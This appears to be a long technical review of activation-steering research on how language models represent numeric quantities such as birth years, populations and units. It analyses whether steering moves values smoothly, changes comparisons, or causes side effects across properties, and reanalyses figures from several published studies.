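A model that split its probability between the two original bell curves would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be 224. So an expected value that changes smoothly, like the expected year for Popper, does not prove that the model passes through the values in between.

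Discrete output can't be the only reason that steering produces jumps, because jumps also occur in models that don't choose between tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. When they moved the network's activations in a straight line to change the car's position, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that straight-line steering in image generators can also leave an attribute unchanged and then switch it abruptly to the target.

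### Steps along the curve

The output can jump even when steering follows a curve. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used the method of Wurgaft and colleagues to draw a closed curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for the seven days of the week, then steered around it in equal steps. Edits at layer 28 changed the output fairly smoothly, but with edits at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. These jumps grew sharper from layer to layer.

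Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days and larger everywhere between them. When they removed the names of the days from the possible outputs, the pattern weakened but did not disappear, so the choice of output token explains only part of it.

The points between the days seem to have no meaning in the model. For example, the point halfway from Wednesday to Thursday does not seem to represent Wednesday evening. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction for early and late times changed the prediction by one to two hours. A curve fitted through average activations can't reveal such gaps, because the fitting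 method fills them in. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem, that averages can lie near a line even if individual activations do not.

If birth years behaved like weekdays, small pushes would leave even the probabilities nearly unchanged. If the stated year jumps because the output is discrete, the probabilities should instead shift steadily while the answer stays the same. Recording the expected year at closely spaced edit weights would help to distinguish these explanations. Weekdays may be a special case, though, because there are only seven of them and nothing in between. Gupta and colleagues did not test a continuous quantity, and years, with a couple of hundred common values, fall somewhere between weekdays and a continuous quantity.

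The depth of the edit matters when comparing these studies. At layer 28 of 32, an activation is only a few layers from the logits, so a straight push changes each logit at a nearly constant rate. If the model gives 45 a low logit both when the answer is 20 and when it is 70, then 45 also has a low logit everywhere on the straight line between them, and the model never outputs it. The model skipped 1915 for the same reason. Near the output, then, curvature and discrete output are largely the same phenomenon. Heinzerling and Inui edited much earlier, where the remaining layers can sharpen a gradual change into steps, so even a well-fitted curve might not remove the plateaus.

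### Why a straight push can still preserve order

The failures of straight-line steering are compatible with the 2024 results because the two kinds of experiment used different paths and different criteria for success. Wurgaft and colleagues interpolated between two known points, such as the average activations for 36 and 91. Both ends of the path are typical of what the model computes, so only the middle is in question, and they wanted every age in between to appear in turn. Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of one fixed vector to Popper's activation. That path has no known end, and they tested only whether the stated year rises along it. If the stated age jumped from 36 to 91 halfway along a path, it would fail the first test badly but still have a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with position on the path.

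A fixed vector preserves order as long as the curve keeps advancing along it, even if the curve bends in other directions. Modell's results suggest that release years meet this condition in Llama 2 7B. At every layer, the function that a linear probe could match most closely was almost exactly the year itself. The other functions describe how the curve bends, and moving in a straight line does not follow those bends. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar arrangement in Qwen2.5 7B, where numbers lie on a curve but a single straight direction controls which of two numbers the model treats as larger.

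The curve for longitude, however, has to turn back somewhere if the model places 179° east next to 179° west. A straight push that raises one city's longitude could then lower another's, which may be part of the reason longitude had one of the lowest average correlations in the 2024 study.

We don't yet know whether curvature causes the jumps in birth years. None of these studies compared steering along a straight direction with steering along a fitted curve of birth years, using the same people, layer and push length and recording the full probabilities. The work on ages comes closest, but there the model had just computed the numbers from the prompt and was about to write them down, whereas a birth year is recalled from memory and passes through many more layers after the edit.

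## Do steered numbers change the model's comparisons?

Steering can change the birth year a model writes for Lionel Messi without changing the birth year it uses to compare him with other people. It might only make some digits more likely in the written answer. A question such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" is a stronger test because the answer is Yes or No, not a number. If steering moves the birth year used in the comparison, the answer should change from Yes to No when Messi's year becomes earlier than Cristiano's, a point we can work out in advance.

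Messi was born in 1987. Suppose steering downward lowers the birth year the model outputs for him, as in the invented second row below. We then ask the model whether Cristiano Ronaldo (born 1985), Diego Maradona (1960) and Pelé (1940) were born before him.

| Edit weight | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth year for Messi | 1987 | 1980 | 1955 | 1930 |
| Ronaldo born before Messi? | Yes | No | No | No |
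| Maradona born before Messi? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pelé born before Messi? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each answer should change when Messi's stated year passes the other player's. An upward push should change none of them. If we replace "before" with "after", every answer in the table should reverse. A direction that only makes the model more likely to answer No would fail the last check, because it would produce No for both wordings.

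### Flipped answers about births, deaths and latitudes

El-Shangiti and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test. They paired entities whose values the model knew and wrote 5,000 yes-or-no questions about them. The questions covered birth years, death years and latitudes for Llama 3 8B, but only birth years for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They fitted PLS to activations at the last token of each name in the comparison questions. They then shifted the second name's activations along the first PLS component, one layer at a time, and left the first name's unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, this flipped clearly more answers about births and deaths than shifting along a random direction did. The difference was much smaller for latitude.

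The push worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral 7B, its effect peaked around layer 11 of 32 and disappeared by layer 16. In Qwen2.5 7B, it peaked near layers 3 and 12 of 28 and disappeared at about layer 16. This timing makes sense if the model has to carry information from the second name to the end of the question, where it answers, because editing the name after that transfer would be too late to change the answer.

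Recall may depend on the name until later layers. In Heinzerling and Inui's search for where to steer, steering the activations at the name still affected the stated year 80% of the way through Llama 2 7B's layers, although the effect may have been tiny by then.

The flip rates are harder to interpret than the comparison with random directions suggests, because El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, even if it didn't change in the predicted direction. Suppose the model answers Yes to 50 of 100 questions like "Was A born before B?", and we push B's birth year up until B is always younger. The 50 No answers should become Yes, for a flip rate of 50%. But a push that made the model say Yes to every question, regardless of birth year, would also flip 50 answers, and a push that made it guess at random would flip 50 on average.

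The random directions help rule out general disruption, although El-Shangiti and colleagues don't state whether they gave the random vectors the same length as the PLS push. They do less to rule out the possibility that the PLS direction partly encodes "Yes". The model has already read the first name when it reaches the second, so the activation there may contain part of a comparison. The second person's birth year also predicts the answer, since someone born late is more likely to be the younger of the two. If the two birth years in each pair are independent, the correlation between the second person's rank by birth year and a Yes answer is about 0.58. A PLS direction fitted to birth year could therefore also capture some of the answer.

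All ten birth-year wordings that El-Shangiti and colleagues tried ask whether the first person was born earlier, so a later birth year for the second person always favours Yes. Asking whether the first person was born after the second would separate a change in the birth year from a bias towards Yes.

They also did not explore how the results depend on the size of the push, which they list as a limitation. Without a range of sizes, we can't tell whether pairs born two years apart flip before pairs born fifty years apart. They also don't report what birth year the model states under the same push. Their experiment is good evidence that the direction influences comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the direction does so by moving one birth year past the other.

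The latitude result is also harder to interpret because, even with the best of ten wordings, Llama 3 8B got only 56% of latitude comparisons right before any steering, compared with about 75% for births and deaths. If the model truly compares some pairs and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of success, it would be comparing only 12% of the latitude pairs. Nearly four in five of its correct latitude answers would then be lucky guesses, compared with about one in three for births. A push in any direction can easily flip a guess, which could explain why random pushes did nearly as well for latitude. El-Shangiti and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

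The other two models were also poor at comparisons before steering. With the best wording, Mistral 7B was right 67% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 58%. On four wordings that asked for True or False, or Correct or Incorrect, Qwen scored below 10%. Guessing would do far better, so the model must often have answered in some other form.

### Comparisons that ignore known numbers

Llama 3 8B often failed to use the latitudes it had learned when comparing places. The questions covered only places whose latitudes it could output, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain its errors.

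Language models' comparisons often disagree with the numbers they give. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare mountains by elevation, cities by population, rivers by length and so on. They also asked for each number separately. Ranking the entities by the model's own numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than asking it to compare them directly. The smallest models barely beat guessing on direct comparisons.

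Lehmann and colleagues then measured what the models relied on instead. They built a balanced set of questions in which four cues varied independently: which entity came first, which was more popular, which had a name more closely associated with words like "longest", and which the model gave the larger number. Order had the strongest effect. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to choose. When the larger entity was also the more popular one, models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right.

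For the smaller models, a simple formula based on order, popularity and word associations predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when those numbers were accurate, but models with 7 or 8 billion, the size most steering studies use, did not. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B produced more accurate numbers than some much larger models, yet compared entities less accurately.

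An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that steering failed to move the number. Steering may have moved Messi's birth year while the model chose the more famous player instead of comparing birth years. The direction may also be the problem, as with the least-squares probe of Emneby and colleagues. A better test would use only pairs that the model compares correctly in both orders, and would check which year the model states under the same steering.

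Models can compute the right comparison and still answer incorrectly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A linear classifier fitted to the activations at the end of the question identified the larger number with at least 93% accuracy in all seven open models they tested. The models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B nearly always chose the second number, so steering either number's internal value might not have changed their answers.

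Yuchi and colleagues trained seven models on such comparisons, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. When the training also rewarded activations from which a classifier could read the comparison, the average rose to 95%. That suggests the internal comparison and the answer are connected, although one model did slightly worse with the extra reward. The study did not edit activations while the models were answering.

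### Numbers, durations and distances

A preregistered psychophysics study (one that fixes its hypotheses and success criteria before collecting data) tested steering on quantities written in the prompt instead of recalled facts. It covered plain numbers, durations and distances in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In both models, similarities between activations fitted a logarithmic spacing better than a linear one for all three quantities.

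The steering test used ridge regression to find a direction for the logarithm of a number, then steered the activations along it at four strengths on 200 prompts. In the preregistered version, the models compared numbers written in digits, as in "Which is larger, 47 or 83?" Both models missed the 75% criterion for success, with Llama reaching 51.5% and Mistral 43.0%.

One explanation is that the questions were too easy. The models answered 97.6% and 99.4% of them correctly without steering, which leaves little room for a small push to change the answer. But this makes the failure uninformative only for small pushes. A push that really turned 47 into 90 should reverse even an easy comparison. (Digit comparisons were not always easy for Mistral. On another set in the same study, it scored 50% because it favoured one position.)

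An exploratory follow-up used approximate comparisons, with the two numbers in different formats. Llama got 78.6% of these right and Mistral 74.4%, so there was more room for change. The next table gives the average absolute change in the answer's probability and compares it with the change from a push in a random direction.

| Model and layer | Change in probability | Ratio to random direction |
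|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 points | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.1 or 1.1 points | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 points | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.1 points | 2.29 |

The study gives inconsistent figures for Llama's layer 23. Its results table gives 0.1 points, while its discussion gives 1.1 points for the number direction and 0.9 for a random one. The figures in the discussion match the ratio of 1.22. For 0.1 to fit that ratio, the random direction would have to change the probability by only about 0.08 points. Either way, pushing along the number direction at layer 23 had little more effect than pushing along a random one, whereas at layer 5 it had about four times the effect of a random push.

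The geometry showed the opposite pattern, with logarithmic spacing only modestly clear at layer 5 and clearest at layer 23. Activations can therefore be clearly arranged by size in a layer where moving them has almost no specific effect on comparisons. The arrangement in late layers may serve some other purpose, such as predicting the words that follow. Late layers might also use size in a way that a push along one direction can't affect. The contrast between early and late layers is less clear in Mistral, where pushing activations in the late layer had a weak effect, but still more than twice that of a random push.

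Even the largest effect, a shift of 2.8 points, is small. It flips an answer only if the model was already almost undecided, so it is much weaker than the change of birth year in the Messi example. But at layer 5 in Llama, the effect grew steadily with the strength of the push and had the predicted sign, which random disruption would not produce.

The direction is poorly determined because the regression fit 4,096 weights to only 26 values. Those values impose at most 26 conditions on the weights, which leaves at least 4,070 dimensions in which the weights can vary without changing the fit. The ridge penalty, not the model, determines which of these equally good solutions the regression returns.

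The study found a correlation above 0.80 between this direction and the first principal component of the activations. This makes it more likely that the direction follows the main arrangement of the numbers. But the study did not try several directions that fit equally well, and another might have moved the answers much more or much less.

### Why "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" lie apart

The models could not compare durations or distances. Llama got 47.9% of the duration questions and 49.7% of the distance questions right, and Mistral got 47.1% and 50.0%. Yet the activations for both quantities had about as clear a logarithmic arrangement as those for plain numbers.

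A likely explanation is that the prompts mixed seconds with minutes and hours. The activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for different durations in the same unit. The model seems to order the written forms by size within each unit without giving equal durations similar activations. The preregistered plan was to switch to a single unit if this happened, but the study did not run that version. The models may therefore be able to compare durations but fail to convert between units.

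Low similarity also doesn't rule out a shared scale for duration. Similarity depends on the whole activation, which should differ because "seconds" and "minutes" are different words. The two phrases could still have the same value along one direction. We need to test whether the model uses such a direction when it compares quantities in different units.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, ran this kind of test on lengths and masses. Their questions took the form "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The right answer depends on the sign of

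log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the written numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is log 110 − log 1.2 = 1.96 and the unit difference is log 0.01 − log 1 = −2. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

A model could compute this sum in two natural ways. It could convert each quantity to a common scale, giving log r₁ + log s₁ and log r₂ + log s₂, and then compare the results. Or it could compute the number difference and the unit difference separately and then combine them. Both methods give the right answer if carried out exactly, but their intermediate values differ.

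Sasaki and colleagues used DAS, which learns directions from the results of interchanges, to look for each set of intermediate values. Suppose one source question compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, and another compares 5 km with 3 m. To test for separate differences, they would take the number difference from the first question, 1.96, and the unit difference from the second, 3. The sum is positive, so the model should now choose the first quantity. To test for a common scale, they would take the first length from one question, 110 cm, and the second length from the other, 3 m, and the model should now choose the second quantity.

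The next table shows the share of interchanges that produced the predicted answer when Sasaki and colleagues used separate number and unit differences. The results are for metric lengths in Qwen3 4B and come from three training runs with different random starts. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Training run | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
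| Second | 0.883 | 0.916 | 0.928 | 0.917 |
| Third | 0.879 | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.935 |

The common-scale version scored above chance but below the separate differences at every layer Sasaki and colleagues report, though they plot its scores without giving the values. A version with four separate ingredients, the two numbers and the two units, also scored lower than the separate differences. The ranking was the same in the other models they tested, for imperial units and for masses.

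The token chosen for the comparison may favour the separate differences. Sasaki and colleagues first found that interchanging these differences worked best at the last token of the second unit, and then compared all the versions there. A model that converted each length to a common scale might represent the first length at its own tokens, several words earlier. The common-scale version might do better if researchers looked for each length at that length's own tokens.

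Sasaki and colleagues also call the separate differences heuristics, but the interchanges alone don't establish this, because adding the exact number difference to the exact unit difference is a correct method. The model's mistakes are better evidence of a rough shortcut. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the researchers tried to predict how strongly Qwen3 4B preferred one answer. The correct sum explained only 2% of the variance, while the signs of the two differences (which number is larger and which unit is larger) explained 76%.

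These results are evidence against the model placing "110 cm" and "1.2 m" on a single length axis before comparing them. They don't rule out such an axis, because the common-scale interchanges worked better than chance. The edits were also much larger than a push along one direction, since each of the two variables had 512 dimensions. The ranking stayed the same when Sasaki and colleagues used 128 for each.

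A direction that raises the stated elevation of a town might also act on the written number rather than the height itself. One test, which none of these studies ran, would be to steer by the same amount while asking for the elevation in metres and then in feet. If steering changes the height, the answer in feet should stay about 3.28 times the answer in metres. If it changes only the number, that ratio could change.

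All of this concerns models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. When Sasaki and colleagues let a version of Qwen3 4B reason in writing, it converted the units before comparing, turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm. Lehmann and colleagues found that written reasoning made models of every size rely more on their own numbers. Steering could change comparisons more simply in a model that reasons in writing. If steering makes the model write that Messi was born in 1930, the model can use that written year to conclude that Ronaldo was born later, even if the birth-year direction plays no part in the comparison.

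## Does steering one quantity also move others?

When Heinzerling and Inui pushed Llama 2 13B's activations along a direction fitted to the populations of towns, the birth years the model gave for people tended to get later. A change like this, in a quantity that the direction was not fitted to, is a side effect. Side effects are the main evidence that different quantities share a magnitude code inside the model, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers measured the effects.

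### Four possible arrangements

Birth years, populations and elevations could be arranged in activation space in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Angle between two properties' directions | Side effects | Effect of removing the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-to-large axis for everything | Near 0° | As strong as the intended effect | All control disappears |
| A separate axis for each property | Near 90° | No more than from a random push | No shared part to remove |
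| A shared part plus specific parts | In between | Weaker than the intended effect | Side effects disappear, some control remains |
| Separate subspaces with the same layout | Near 90° | No more than from a random push | No shared part to remove |

We can't use steering to distinguish separate axes from separate subspaces with the same layout, because steering one quantity doesn't move the others in either case. We would have to compare the layouts, for example by checking whether a rotation that aligns some birth years with some populations also aligns the rest. Even a matching layout doesn't imply a shared axis. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* found logarithmic spacing for numbers, durations and distances, but each could have that spacing in its own subspace.

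The mixed arrangement is easiest to see with numbers. Let s be a shared direction, b a direction specific to birth year and p one specific to population, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Suppose the two directions that a regression finds are

u_birth = 0.8s + 0.6b

u_population = 0.8s + 0.6p

The birth-year and population directions both have length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore their dot product, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they are about 50° apart. A push of 10 along the birth-year direction raises the reading along the population direction by 6.4, entirely through their shared component s.

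*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more concepts than dimensions must let some of their directions overlap. That limit would not explain a cosine of 0.64 between the directions for two of the nine numeric properties in Llama 2 13B. The model has 5,120 dimensions, far more than nine perpendicular directions need, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only about 0.014.

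### The nine-by-nine test

Heinzerling and Inui measured side effects by repeating the steering test with a question about a different property from the one the direction was fitted to. The scores are again mean Spearman correlations. Nine properties give 81 combinations, of which nine are intended effects and 72 are side effects. They did not report the angles between their directions.

In Llama 2 7B, the reported average intended effect is 0.65 and the average side effect is 0.53. In Llama 2 13B, the figures are 0.85 and 0.58. A proposed hypothesis, which needs more work, is that properties in the smaller model may share a subspace for generic small-to-large ranges. The larger model, where the gap between intended and side effects is wider, would have a mixture of generic and property-specific subspaces.

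The contrast between the models is much smaller if we recalculate the averages from the 162 values printed in the paper's figure. The 13B model's intended effects then average 0.738, not 0.85, and its side effects average 0.575. The gap between them is 0.163, compared with 0.127 in the 7B model, so the difference between the two models' gaps shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.04.

The next table breaks the same calculation down by property. "Own" is the effect of the direction fitted to that property, and "others" is the average effect of the other eight directions on it.

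| Property measured | Own, 13B | Others, 13B | Own, 7B | Others, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Work period start | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Death year | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Latitude | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Population | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Inception | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Longitude | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
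| Area | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If all properties used one axis, a property's own direction would by luck be the best of the nine about one time in nine. It is best or tied for best for seven of the nine properties in the 13B model and for five in the 7B model. So the directions seem partly specific to their properties in both models, and perhaps slightly more so in the larger one. This evidence would be weaker if the researchers had chosen each direction for how well it worked on its own property, since that would raise the values in the "own" columns.

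The table also shows that, in the 13B model, the elevation direction has the weakest side effects of all nine, with an average of 0.52, and moves elevation far better than the other directions do. This is evidence against the idea that elevation steers well, despite its poor regression fit, because its direction simply makes all numbers larger. That explanation fits area better, since directions fitted to other properties move area as well, on average, as its own direction does.

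### People and places

If the model had one code for dates and another for facts about places, side effects should be stronger within each group than between them. I leave out inception because it can apply to both places and organisations. These averages also come from the printed figure.

| Direction fitted to | Property measured | 13B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's dates | Another of the person's dates | 0.70 | 0.68 |
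| A person's dates | A place property | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| A place property | A person's dates | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| A place property | Another place property | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Dates form a group in the first two rows, where directions for birth, death and the start of working life move each other more than they move facts about places. The place properties do not form a group, because their directions move people's dates more than they move each other. The most striking case is population, whose direction in the 13B model scores 0.76 on birth year and only 0.65 on population itself.

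Steering moves birth year more readily than population, whichever direction is used. The directions fitted to other properties average 0.66 on birth year and 0.49 on population. Relative to those averages, the population direction has a larger effect on population than on birth year, so it isn't just a birth-year direction. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found something similar for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three open models. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour they measured, not on which one they steered.

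The figure's labels and caption are inconsistent, so it is unclear which way to read the figure. According to the labels, the rows show the fitted property and the columns show the measured one, so the effect of birth-year directions on death year in the 13B model is 0.66. The caption gives 0.68, the value in the cell for the reverse effect. The caption may be wrong, or the row and column labels may be switched. If the labels are switched, the two middle rows of the table swap, and 0.76 is the effect of the birth-year direction on population. The first and last rows and the overall averages would not change.

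### Why is every side effect positive?

All 72 side effects are positive in both models, which seems to be strong evidence for a shared axis. If each direction's side effects all had the same sign, and that sign were random, all nine directions would come out positive only once in 512 times. "Further east" and "further north" are larger only as numbers, so if the longitude and latitude directions also raise elevations and birth years, the shared part may concern the number in the answer more than any physical size.

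Ong and colleagues found that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite directions. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

Two details of the numeric test could produce positive values without a shared axis, and Heinzerling and Inui leave both unclear. The first is whether the averages use absolute correlations. They write the ordinary signed coefficient and don't mention absolute values, so they probably kept the signs. If they did take absolute values, even steering along a meaningless direction would look effective.

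Suppose a push in an arbitrary direction changes a town's stated population once, at some edit weight, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. If a fraction f of the weights lies below that point, the Spearman correlation between edit weight and stated population is ±√(3f(1 − f)). The signed correlations would average about zero across towns that respond independently. If the change is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of weights, the absolute correlations would average √3 × π/8, or 0.68, which is higher than the average side effect in either model.

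The other detail is which PLS component each value comes from. Heinzerling and Inui tried six components for Popper. If they had picked the best of six for every combination of properties, almost all the values would be positive even if the components' signs were random. At least one of the six would be positive 98% of the time, so only about one of the 72 side effects would be negative.

A control with random directions would resolve most of this, but the 2024 study didn't include one. Ong and colleagues ran such a control and found that random directions changed their scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. They could compare the two because they recorded the size of each change, which a Spearman correlation doesn't measure.

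In the mixed arrangement, a small shared part of the numeric directions could therefore produce the same Spearman correlation as a large one. We can infer little from the averages in the 2024 figure about whether the shared part is 0.8 or 0.1.

Answers that never change are another problem, because their correlation is undefined. Suppose that pushing along the birth-year direction gives a correlation of 1 for the population answers of 5 out of 100 towns and leaves the other 95 answers unchanged. The average correlation is 0.05 if the 95 count as zero and 1 if they are left out. The paper doesn't explain how it treats such cases, but pandas, a software library it cites, leaves out undefined values by default. Leaving them out would inflate side effects more than intended effects if pushes along another property's direction leave the answer unchanged more often than pushes along the property's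 own direction.

Minegishi, Takagi and colleagues (2025) chose the component more carefully in a follow-up on Llama 3.1 8B, *大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用*, a Japanese paper on "scaling vectors" shared between numeric properties. They selected the component with the largest absolute correlation on 30 entities and tested it on 100 others. Steering along the birth-year direction still changed answers about death years, and vice versa. Side effects were also larger for pairs of properties where a regression fitted to one could rank entities by the other.

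The example of Diana Mosley, born in 1910, shows why the sign of the effect matters. The strongest negative push along the chosen birth-year component made the model answer 1960, and the strongest positive push made it answer 1848. The component works well, but its positive direction points towards earlier years. A signed average would count this as a strong negative effect, while an average of absolute values would count it as a strong positive one.

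Minegishi and colleagues also fitted a single regression to all their properties except one, then tested it on the one left out. It could still rank birth years, death years and areas. This is unsurprising for birth years, because the remaining data included death years and the years people started working. They didn't steer along the pooled direction, which would be a good test of a shared axis. If the axis is shared, a direction fitted without any elevations should still move elevations.

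### Do real correlations explain the side effects?

Some side effects might be reasonable. If the model treats Popper as born in 1950 instead of 1902, his death in 1994 is still possible, but a birth year of 2000 should change his death year too. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge this complication, noting that people live for a limited time and that latitude and population are related. In the longer version of the paper, they add that high places tend to have fewer inhabitants.

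Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, measured such relationships in Wikidata. The table compares their correlations with the 2024 side effects in Llama 2 13B and shows both directions of steering for each pair.

| Pair of properties | Correlation in Wikidata | First moves second | Second moves first |
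|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, work period start | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Birth year, death year | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Area, population | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Elevation, population | −0.09 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Area, latitude | −0.26 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Population, latitude | −0.29 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Real correlations could explain the first two rows but not the last three, where the side effects have the wrong sign. In Wikidata, places further north tend to have smaller populations, yet steering either latitude or population up raises the other. Area and population are clearly correlated, but their side effects are among the weakest in the table. The effects of place directions on people's dates are harder still to explain this way, because a person has no elevation or population that could correlate with their birth year.

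Probe results suggest more separation between properties than steering results do. Takagi and colleagues fitted PLS to questions about one property and applied it to questions about another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions had an average absolute correlation of 0.82 with the property they were fitted to, but only 0.25 with other properties. The steering figures for the Llama 2 models are much closer together. The different models may explain part of the gap, but steering one quantity could also change others in later layers, even if they are fairly separate in the activations.

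Their method also separates correlations between the real quantities from mixing of those quantities inside the model. Suppose a probe's predictions correlate with area at 0.7 and contain no other information about population. Since area and population correlate at 0.57, the predictions would still correlate with population at 0.7 × 0.57, or 0.40. A *partial correlation* subtracts this expected correlation, so here it would be zero.

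In Llama 3.1 8B, the area probe still correlated with population at more than 0.4 after this correction, while the population probe correlated with area at less than 0.3. The probe for the start of working life predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the model stores less familiar properties mixed up with more familiar ones. They did not find a single subspace that represents all numeric properties, and their results fit better with overlaps between related properties.

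### A shift of 32 what?

Even if there is a shared part, it is unclear how a change in one quantity would carry over to another. Heinzerling and Inui ask whether steering that adds 100 years to a birth year would also add 100 metres to an elevation, or would change it by an amount that is comparably large for elevations, such as 1,000 metres.

If the marks on the paper's colour scales divide the entities into fifths, the 40th and 60th percentiles are 1905 and 1937 for a person's birth year, 114 and 242 metres for a place's elevation, and 53,931 and 161,694 for its population. The next table shows how much a push that moves a birth year from 1905 to 1937 would change elevation and population under three possible shared scales.

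| Shared scale | Elevation, starting at 114 m | Population, starting at 53,931 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, so the push adds 32 | 146 m | 53,963 |
| Logarithmic, so it adds 1.7% | 116 m | 54,837 |
| Relative to other entities, so it adds 20 percentiles | 242 m | 161,694 |

These predictions differ enough for an experiment to distinguish them, but a Spearman correlation can't, because all three are increases. Rounding could also hide the side effect, since the model may well write "54,000" both before and after an absolute shift of 32. Recording the probabilities of the possible answers, as Emneby and colleagues did with decades, would help.

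The relative scale is closest to the idea of a generic small-to-large range. It would also require the most processing in later layers, which would have to convert the same internal shift into 32 years for a person and over 100,000 inhabitants for a town.

### Removing the shared part

If directions have shared and specific parts, we can try to steer with the specific part alone. For a shared direction s of length 1, the specific part of a direction u is

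u′ = u − (s·u)s

In the earlier example, removing the shared part turns 0.8s + 0.6b into 0.6b, which no longer overlaps with the population direction. If the shared part caused the side effects, they should disappear. If it also caused most of the change in birth years, much of that intended effect should disappear too.

We don't know s and have to estimate it, for example by averaging the directions for several properties. With nine directions built like those in the example, the average has a cosine of 0.97 with the true s. With only two, the cosine is 0.88. More seriously, the remainders left after subtracting the average from each of the two directions must point in exactly opposite ways. Pushing towards later birth years along one remainder would then lower the reading for population, even if the model has no such trade-off. With nine directions, the remainders have a cosine of only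 −0.125 with one another.

*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this subtraction to steer several behaviours at once. The method averages the activations for each behaviour and takes the main directions of those averages as a shared subspace. It removes this subspace from the activations for the first behaviour and keeps the strongest remaining directions as that behaviour's private subspace. For each later behaviour, it also removes all earlier private subspaces. A small network then learns how much to use each dimension. On Llama 3 8B, the method raised one measure of truthfulness from 45.6 to 56.3 and accuracy on a test of social bias from 0.608 to 0.645.

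The method would need changes before it could separate numeric properties. The average activations for questions about birth years and populations probably share a component for having a numeric answer, not a direction from small to large. Looking for the shared subspace among the fitted directions would make more sense. The order of the properties also matters. If birth year came first, its private subspace would include everything shared only by birth year and death year, and the private subspace for death year would exclude it.

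Perpendicular directions may still interfere, because the layers after the edit can mix them. For example, if an edit moves an activation by (1, 0) and a later layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, the change becomes (1, 0.5), and anything that depends on the second coordinate changes as well. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Cosine is also symmetric, so it can't explain why the effect between birth year and population in Llama 2 13B is 0.76 one way and 0.36 the other.

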